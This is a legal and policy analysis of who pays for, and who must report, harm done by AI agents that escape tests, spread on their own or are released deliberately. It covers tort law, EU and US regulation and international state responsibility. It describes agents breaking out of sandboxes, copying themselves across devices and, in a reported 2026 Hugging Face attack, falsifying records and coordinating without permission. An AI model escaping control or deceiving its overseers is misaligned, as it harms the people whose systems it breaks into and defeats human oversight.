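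Strict liability wouldn't be enough for the largest disasters. Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, in smaller cases. Suppose one escape in a thousand leads to a $50 billion disaster and the others do modest damage. Charging the developer an extra $50 million for each modest escape would collect roughly the expected cost of the disaster in advance. The framework Weil presented at Harvard in February 2026 also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

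Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. A model might teach thousands of people to program, one of whom then steals from a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for that theft, it might stop offering lessons that are overwhelmingly useful. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough to stop a developer from blocking a useful but risky answer.

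The existing doctrine also creates problems for Weil's argument. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Under one influential summary of the law, an activity in common use cannot qualify, so the argument will get weaker as more companies build powerful models.

These objections matter much less when an agent escapes from a test, because the developer is using the agent, not selling it, and few companies run unfiltered hacking agents. The public's interest in cheap programming lessons has little bearing on whether the developer should pay when such a test goes wrong. A defendant might argue that good isolation makes these tests safe, so they aren't abnormally dangerous. But if good isolation would have prevented the escape, the victim can bring an ordinary negligence claim against the developer for not using it. Strict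 liability for abnormally dangerous activities normally covers only physical harm, so it would not help the retailer.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much to expect from courts. In 2024, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues described tort law as mostly a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. The retailer's case favours Ramakrishnan's view, because a developer that doesn't have to pay for lost business has less reason to prevent it.

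An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette (2026) compares AI agents to dogs of varying danger, whose owners are responsible for them, and to a wild fox, whose victim has nobody to sue. Even an agent that spreads with no apparent owner is more like an escaped tiger than a wild fox, because somebody started the first copy. Under the law on animals, a keeper doesn't normally avoid liability just because the tiger got out. The victim's problem is finding the keeper, which is a proof gap.

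### Is software a product?

A business that sells a defective product may be liable for injuries the product causes, even if the victim can't prove the business was careless. US law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated a ride-hailing app as one in 2025 and a California trial court that refused to treat social media platforms as products in 2023. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that an AI chatbot was a product. The parties have since settled, so no appeals court will review that ruling.

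American product liability would not help victims of an agent that escapes during testing, because it covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. It also doesn't cover stolen model weights or many open-source releases.

The delegated task gives rise to a more promising claim, because the shop owner's assistant has reached the public. A member of her trade association could cite the AgentWorm experiments to argue that the assistant's design is defective because its sandbox is off by default. But the rule on purely financial loss may defeat this claim too if his only loss is stolen money.

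### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product throughout the EU. Its preamble specifically includes AI systems, even if customers use them over the internet. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it uncertain whether software counted as a product.

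A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but member states may remove this defence for particular categories of product.

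Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without having to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

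The directive covers a narrow range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately. If our householder kept invoices from a small business among her family photographs, she could claim for the photographs but not the invoices. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or leaks of private data.

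The directive might cover an agent that escapes during a test, even if it was never on sale, because a "manufacturer" includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and a product can enter service when a business first uses it in the EU. A court would have to decide whether a security test counts as commercial use. If the test took place in California and the model had never reached the European market, the directive apparently would not apply, even if the agent injured a patient in Paris.

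The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025. The directive would have applied to claims based on fault, including those brought by businesses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Its withdrawal left those matters to national law. The retailer may do better in France, which generally allows claims for purely financial loss, than in Germany, which generally doesn't. The directive would not have removed that difference, because it dealt with proof and let each country decide which types of loss can be compensated.

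### What the three victims recover

The table shows what each victim could recover from the developer. The routes are alternatives, so nobody receives the same loss twice.

| Route | Patient, $500,000 | Retailer, $800,000 | Householder, $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Probably all of it, if she proves causation | Probably nothing | All of it, if files count as property |
| US vicarious liability | Nothing at present | Nothing | Nothing at present |
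| US strict liability | All of it, if a court accepts Weil's argument | Nothing | All of it, on the same condition and if files count as property |
| US product liability | Nothing, because the developer distributed no product | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU directive | Up to all of it, if the agent was on the market or in service in the EU | Nothing | All of it, if she used the files only privately |

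The patient could also sue the hospital if it had no sensible plan for treating people when its computers failed. The retailer could make a claim under its contract with the hosting company, but such contracts often promise only a refund of fees for the days the service was down. If the retailer pays $3,000 a month, the refund would be about $400.

### When nobody controls the agent

Now suppose the same damage comes from ownerless spread and investigators can't identify who released the first copy. The patient has a claim only if the hospital was careless, and the retailer has only its hosting contract and its own insurance.

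The householder may have a claim in Europe if the agent reached her files through a defective device, such as a cheap TV box. The European Union directive makes a manufacturer liable for failing to supply necessary security updates within its control, and a third party's attack doesn't reduce that liability. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim her $1,500 from the importer. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, she can claim it from the company that stored and shipped the box. She might get less if she neglected to install an update.

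Most victims of agents that spread without an owner would benefit more from a compensation fund than from another defendant to sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The European directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up such schemes for people harmed by defective products, preferably without tax funding.

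### When the model is open-weight

In the deliberate release, the man who told his agent to spread is liable to the patient for $500,000 and probably to the householder for $1,500. The retailer's claim is less certain, because he may not have known the retailer existed. None of them is likely to collect much from him, so they will try to recover from the company that published the model.

In an American negligence suit, the patient would have to show that the company had a duty to prevent this kind of crime, that the criminal used its model, and that a more careful release would have stopped him. A closed model's logs might prove that he used it, but the developer of an open-weight model would have no such logs. Ramakrishnan observes that this gives companies a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release, though a jury could hold that choice against them. The company would also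 argue that the criminal could have used another model. The patient would probably recover nothing unless she found evidence such as an internal test showing that the company released the model despite knowing it could run such an attack.

The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A model may not qualify if its licence restricts its use or if a company gives it away to support a paid service. Even if the exemption does not apply, the patient would have to show that following a criminal's instructions makes a model defective. The directive takes account of foreseeable use, and its preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". A ransomware attack is hard to describe that way. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards and then sells the altered version is easier to hold liable, because the directive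 treats a person who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

### Contract terms that move the loss

Providers of AI agents can use contracts to pass losses on to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If a logistics company gives such an agent a lawful task, and the agent damages a supplier's systems, the company might pay the supplier $300,000. Under terms like these, the company may be unable to recover any of that money from the provider, even though the provider had far more control over how the model behaved.

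The patient and the householder never signed the contract, so it doesn't limit their claims against the provider. But if the customer also promised to reimburse the provider, the contract may determine which company ultimately pays. In Europe, no contract can reduce what a company owes an injured person under the directive. Businesses can still divide some of the costs among themselves, and a small software maker can have a larger manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from it.

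### Insolvency and insurance exclusions

Injured patients can collect only what the defendant can pay. If the outbreak injured 5,000 patients as badly as the first, they would be owed $2.5 billion, or $500,000 each. A developer with $1 billion in assets and $200 million of insurance could pay each of them at most $240,000, before legal costs and other creditors. A stricter liability rule would not close the remaining remedy gap of $260,000 per patient. Weil and colleagues warn that the largest AI disasters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than insurers can cover.

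Insurance may not cover smaller losses either. American general liability policies commonly state that electronic data isn't tangible property, which could leave a company uninsured against the householder's claim. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks since 2023. The retailer's own policy might contain such an exclusion. But insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, which would be difficult if nobody knew who released the agent.

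Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya worm, arguing that the attack was an act of war and so fell under their policies' war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, almost six years after the attack, and the remaining insurers later settled.

Insolvency also affects the choice between negligence and strict liability. Suppose a developer with $1 billion faces a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and a $6 million precaution would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the developer can never pay more than $1 billion, so the precaution saves it only $5 million in expected payments. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the same precaution saves it $10 million. Ramakrishnan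 counts this among the disadvantages of strict liability.

Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would partly address this, because an insurer that has to pay claims could require the precaution or charge more without it. To set premiums, though, the insurer would have to estimate how often agents escape and how much damage they do, and only the developers it would be insuring have substantial records of either.

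## Testing the duties that apply before harm occurs

Courts usually see a developer's records of escaped agents only after an investigation or a lawsuit has begun. Regulators can demand information and precautions earlier. The European Union and three American states now impose such duties on developers of the most powerful models. If an escaped agent breaks into another company and copies its data without hurting anyone, the developer probably has to report it under the European rules but probably not under the American ones.

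### Europe's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through the European market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires providers to assess and reduce these risks, protect the model against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the risks to consider.

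These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine providers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 in some other way. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the risks the Code identifies include loss of human control and cyber attacks. The Code also treats a model that copies itself out of secure storage as an insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

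Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the removal of model weights from secure storage, whether by the model or by an intruder. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Signatories must report even if they only have a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event.

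A developer could try to avoid the five-day rule by relying on the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail. A developer whose agent had only copied some private code could therefore argue that there was nothing to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The better reading is that signatories must report, since a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches would otherwise have little purpose.

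### Devices and software sold in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected devices and commercial software, so it mostly regulates the makers of products that an agent might break into. These makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The regulation, as adopted in 2024, applies these requirements to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027. The millions of off-brand TV boxes already in people's homes, like those in Anthropic's experiment, are therefore generally exempt.

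Reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover older products. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw has 24 hours to warn a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send them a fuller notification. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

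A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it. The man in the deliberate release is a malicious actor. In a test escape, the developer means no harm and the agent isn't a legal person, so a manufacturer might argue that it has nothing to report. A regulator would probably reject this argument, because the flaw is equally dangerous to other customers no matter who found it first.

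The requirement for secure defaults could help in the delegated task, where the assistant's sandbox was off. A company that sells such an assistant in the EU after December 2027 will have to justify that setting. But the regulation largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which may include many open-source assistants.

### Three American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York revised its law to match SB 53 more closely. Illinois followed with SB 315. All three laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million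 have extra duties.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights, respond to incidents and manage the risks of using their models internally. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody was hurt. For example, a company could be fined if it promised to keep its test networks isolated and then ignored a known security flaw. This may be the most useful preventive duty in the three laws, but it gives developers a reason to promise very little. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes it somewhat harder for them to be vague by requiring them to describe "in detail" how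 they handle each subject.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

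A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions virtually identical. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Extortion and theft also qualify if they would be crimes when committed by a human. The legislatures have written a version of the human comparison into law, and a state doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the conduct.

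| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches under the Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected devices and software | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents | 24 hours, then 72 hours | 2.5% of turnover or €15 million | Reporting September 2026, security December 2027 |
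| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027, frameworks and audits January 2028 |

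In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The AI Act allows much larger fines than the three state laws. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million under the Act, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in any of the states. The states can fine only large developers for failing to report a critical safety incident. A company with $300 million in revenue must also report such incidents, but the state laws set no penalty if it doesn't.

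Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and reports any material departures from the Act's requirements. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that also provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that abandons it breaks no law. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so a company could face legal consequences if it told the public it was following the accord when it wasn't.

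### An agent found on day 11

Suppose that on day 0, in February 2027, an agent leaves a large developer's test network through an unknown flaw in a commercial gateway product. On day 2 it breaks into another company's systems and copies private code. The developer discovers this on day 11 and tells the gateway's manufacturer the same day. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $4 million. The developer sells its models in Europe, has signed the Code and is above every threshold for compute and revenue.

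| Report | Recipient | Last day | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's warning | Incident response team and EU cybersecurity agency | Day 12 | Probably, despite the "malicious actor" wording |
| Manufacturer's fuller notification | The same bodies | Day 14 | Probably, for the same reason |
| Developer's report in New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Day 14 | Probably not |
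| Developer's report in Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Day 14 | Probably not |
| Developer's report in Europe | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Day 16 | Probably, if the Code covers the test |
| Developer's report in California | Office of Emergency Services | Day 26 | Probably not |

While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, starting by day 44. If the developer resolves the incident on day 20, the final report is due by day 80.

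The reporting deadlines depend on when the developer learns of an incident, so poor monitoring can delay them. The Code and the laws in New York and Illinois reduce this advantage. If staff traced a security alert to the agent on day 4 and had good reason to suspect a break-in, the report under the European Code would be due on day 9. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue that it had not discovered the incident until someone confirmed the suspicion.

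None of these reporting rules requires the developer to notify the company its agent broke into. Reports to the three states are exempt from their public records laws, so the victim might never learn of them. The manufacturer must tell affected users about the flaw in its gateway, but the victim may not be one of them. A developer less forthcoming than Anthropic was in 2026 could meet every deadline in the table while the victim's stolen passwords remained in use.

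### Incidents and models below the thresholds

Under the state laws, a single injury can require a report when a very large financial loss does not. If the agent had disrupted a hospital and caused bodily injury to one patient, the developer would have to report a loss of control in all three states. Damage of $900 million, with no injuries, would not by itself require a report. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage, so even a repeat of that outbreak might not exceed the threshold.

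Developers may also learn too late that an outbreak has caused more than $1 billion in damage. Guan and colleagues built a worm that spread within days. If a developer reports such a worm to an agency 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, the agency can study what happened but may have little chance of containing the worm.

Among the 2026 incidents, the attack on Hugging Face best fits the rule on deception, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records and coordinated without permission. The exemption for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But California would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and investigators found only small falsifications. OpenAI also reported losses of control to the state, though that doesn't prove SB 53 required the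 reports. The state's lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, perhaps because those laws offer broader remedies.

Small models usually fall below the compute thresholds. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Suppose a developer trains a nine-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 8.1 × 10²³ operations

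This is about 8 per cent of the European threshold and less than 1 per cent of the American one. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but the three states have no equivalent power over individual models. Yet Anthropic expects small models to spread across household devices. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require further legislation.

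A lower threshold could bring in universities and start-ups whose models are no more dangerous than thousands of others. Training compute also doesn't measure an agent's harness, which gives it much of its ability to spread.

### Tests before release

The American laws clearly cover internal testing. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, and its incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

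The position in Europe is less certain. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An accidental escape doesn't fit the exception for real-world tests well, because that exception refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory. Signatories of the Code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Act prevails if the two conflict.

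The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from the "development" of these models, and that this word would mean little if every test before release were exempt. Its case would be stronger when a company tests an unfiltered version of a model it already sells. Samwald and colleagues define a model to include its most advanced versions, even those without safety measures. That definition might cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack, but the argument is much harder to make for the unreleased research model.

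OpenAI's escape in May also shows why it matters how the Code treats near misses, which it defines as situations that could have led to a serious incident but didn't. A signatory doesn't have to report each near miss separately, but one that suggests its risks are unacceptable should prompt it to reassess its safety framework. If the Code covers internal tests, a serious reassessment in May or June might have prevented the attack in July.

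### Published weights and hijacked machines

Publishing a model's weights doesn't end the developer's duties. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), the AI Act has an exception to its documentation duties for free and open-source models, but no such exception to its duties on systemic risk. The developer of an open model with systemic risk must assess it before release and report serious incidents afterwards. The Code requires signatories to follow police reports, news and research, and to give outsiders a way to report incidents. These sources partly make up for the missing logs, but the time limit for reporting starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. By then, the developer can do little about copies that other people are running.

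The man in the deliberate release has no duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or under the state laws. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a published model can become responsible for it, but generally only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. A hacking statute covers him adequately once he acts, but nobody has to check what he is building before then.

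When copies spread without an owner, no operator is left to file a report or fix anything. The people whose machines run the copies have no duty under these laws to find or remove them. The original model's developer may have to report the outbreak if the model was large enough, and manufacturers may have to report and repair the flaws that the copies exploit. If the copies run a small model on old TV boxes, even those duties may not apply, because the model is below the thresholds and the manufacturer may have gone out of business.

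### Are these regimes too new to judge?

Most of these duties are so recent that a poor result in 2026 is weak evidence of how well they work. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California is due to start publishing anonymised incident figures in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Regulators may settle some open questions without new legislation. The Commission can explain how it understands serious incidents and internal testing, and New York's office can adopt further reporting rules.

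The state laws may also change before they produce much evidence. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Waiting for experience with the rules makes sense where their wording is uncertain, as it is for internal tests in Europe and for deception in the United States. It makes less sense for the $1 billion threshold, because experience won't change a number written into a statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but that review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. If the state's first annual report counts test escapes in which nobody was hurt and little property was damaged, California is probably applying the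 rule on deception more broadly than its wording suggests.

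## Testing the rules and norms that bind states

The laws tested so far apply to people and companies. But a government can also release an agent, lose control of one during a test, or do nothing while copies on its territory attack another country. The injured country would then have to rely on international law, under which a state can be responsible for a break-in that none of its officials intended. This gives victims an argument that prosecutors lack against a company. However, governments disagree about what several of the rules require, and international courts can generally hear a dispute only if both states have consented.

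### Binding law and voluntary norms

International law binds a state through the treaties it has joined and through custom, meaning practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. A state that breaks a binding rule must stop and repair the harm. The injured state may also try to make it comply by taking countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation.

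Breaking a norm has none of these legal consequences. In 2015, experts from 20 governments agreed at the United Nations on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow their guidance.

Under one norm, a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "internationally wrongful acts" through computers. Strictly speaking, only states commit such acts, so a government that read the norm literally could ignore a criminal's worm. A second UN expert report, from 2021, says the norm also concerns private groups, which suggests that it isn't meant to be read so literally. The report adds that nobody expects a state to monitor everything on its networks.

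States should also answer appropriate requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and requests to reduce attacks from their own territory. They should protect their own critical infrastructure and not harm anyone else's. The norm against harm covers unlawful activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure "or otherwise impairs" its use, so it is unclear whether an accidental shutdown by an escaped agent counts.

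Finally, states should encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and should share remedies. This could leave an adaptive agent fewer flaws to exploit. But intelligence services keep some flaws secret for their own use, as the leak that enabled WannaCry and NotPetya revealed.

### What the United Nations has done about AI agents

A UN working group open to all member states finished five years of talks in July 2025. According to IISD, its final report recognised malicious software as a threat, noted the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure, and described the norms as voluntary and non-binding. Digital Watch reports that during the last negotiations, delegations complained that the draft did not adequately reflect state responsibility and due diligence. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out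 that the group had no mandate to address AI.

The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. This created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, whose first substantive session ran from 20 to 24 July 2026. On the session's second day, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Several governments raised AI agents during that week. In the debate on threats, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the Netherlands said the growing use of agentic AI was speeding up the development of cyber threats. Greece warned about autonomous cyber tools. Canada said the newest models could find vulnerabilities and organise multi-stage attacks autonomously, and France wanted the Mechanism to examine how the voluntary norms apply to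 AI. No agreed text yet explains how they apply. The eleven norms don't mention AI, and EU Cyber Direct says autonomy strains "norms written for human-directed conduct".

The Mechanism's two thematic groups could start this work. UNODA lists their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026, and one group is supposed to deal with specific security problems. However, Germany and South Korea suggested ransomware and critical infrastructure as that group's first topics, so AI agents may come up only as a way of attacking hospitals or power grids.

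A new binding rule is much less likely. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements in July, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that at the Mechanism's organisational session in March, only China said that developing the framework further was as important as carrying it out. The United States said a binding agreement was "impossible" while some members were attacking others, and told delegates not to go "searching for gaps that do not exist". The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any one of these governments can block the others.

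Cameroon was more cautious in the debate on international law, which the United Nations also transcribed by machine. It said that states should examine practice, existing principles and how the technology works rather than presume that the law has gaps, and should consider new obligations only if they conclude that the law does not sufficiently cover a situation. Kiribati, which had a three-person delegation, wanted time to learn the existing law first. Negotiating the UN cybercrime convention had taken nearly all its capacity for three years, and its networks were no better defended afterwards.

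### When an agent's act is the state's act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in its 2001 articles. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

States act through their organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence services, so if an intelligence service runs an AI hacking agent, its conduct counts as the state's. That remains true when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they are acting in an official capacity. A state is responsible if a colonel releases an agent against orders using his unit's computers and authority, but probably not if he does it at home to earn money.

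Private people's conduct counts as a state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to attribute abuses by the contra rebels to the United States, which had financed, trained and equipped them, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of those operations. A government that gives criminals an adaptive agent and suggests some targets might avoid attribution for the same reason. It could still be responsible for supplying the agent, since the Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels.

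Contractors fall in between. Suppose a defence ministry pays an AI company to test a hacking agent on a closed network, and the agent escapes. The company was acting on the ministry's instructions, but those instructions were to keep the agent on the network. Under the Commission's commentary on the articles, the state's responsibility depends on whether such conduct was incidental to the assignment or clearly went beyond it. An escape during the test the ministry ordered looks incidental, but the ministry has more room to argue that the state isn't responsible than if its own staff had run the test.

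In July, the European Union complained about hackers "tolerated by, linked to, or controlled by" a state, according to the United Nations transcript of the session's second meeting. The hackers' acts count as the state's own if it controls them but not if it only tolerates them, although toleration may breach a separate duty of due diligence. The phrase "linked to" could describe almost any relationship.

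### Responsibility without intent

The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intention or even carelessness. The rule a state has broken may add one, as the prohibition of genocide does, but otherwise only the state's conduct matters.

This could make a large difference after a test escape. Suppose the engineers who misconfigured the gateway work for an intelligence service instead of a company. To convict them under the American hacking statute, a prosecutor would still have to prove that they intended to enter the victim's servers. The victim's government would not have to prove that intent in a claim against the engineers' state, but it would need to identify a rule that the intrusion broke.

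Sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, is the obvious rule to test. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by experts convened by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. They concluded that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions such as elections. Costa Rica gave nearly the same list at the UN in July 2026. The experts could not agree on whether lesser effects also violate sovereignty, and espionage is not generally unlawful in itself.

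The state is therefore probably responsible if the agent disables a hospital's scanners, even though nobody wanted that to happen, but probably not if the agent only copies private code, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Criminal law's emphasis is roughly the opposite, because copying code completes an offence under the American statute as long as the intruder meant to get in.

Britain's position removes much of this advantage. Its government has said since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. A victim that accepted this view would have to prove an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. An agent's accidental escape would not be coercion, so purpose would matter if the victim had to rely on the rule against intervention.

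### Acts that nobody foresaw

A government might argue that an agent's unforeseen attack is not the act of any state, because the Commission's articles attribute to states the conduct of organs, persons and entities, and software is none of these. On this argument, officials started a lawful test on their own machines, and the agent then devised the attack by itself. The government could add that the victim can't rely on the rule about disobedient officials, because an agent isn't an official.

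The argument would also excuse a government whose missile went off course. In March 2022, an Indian missile landed in Pakistan after what India called a technical malfunction. India called the firing accidental and expressed regret, but it did not deny that the missile's flight was its own act. An agent has more choice about where it goes than a missile does, but officials gave it a goal, tools and computers to run on. If the agent is their tool, what it does counts as their conduct. Comparing the agent to a human official leads to the same result, because a state is responsible for an attack that an official improvises in the course of his duties.

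*Force majeure* is a better defence. It excuses a state when an irresistible force, or an unforeseen event beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. A state can't use it if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. A service that trains an agent to break into computers and tests it behind one imperfect barrier has arguably done both, especially now that two companies have published accounts of how such barriers fail. The defence would be stronger if a saboteur had opened the network.

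No international court appears to have ruled on an autonomous agent yet, so this is still a prediction. But governments have had to react to self-spreading programs that may have done more damage than their creators wanted.

### WannaCry and NotPetya as state practice

In December 2017, seven months after WannaCry, the United States publicly blamed North Korea for the attack, and Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand supported the accusation. In February 2018, several governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a worm that had entered Ukraine through an update to a local accounting program and then disabled computers at companies around the world, including some in Russia. North Korea and Russia denied involvement.

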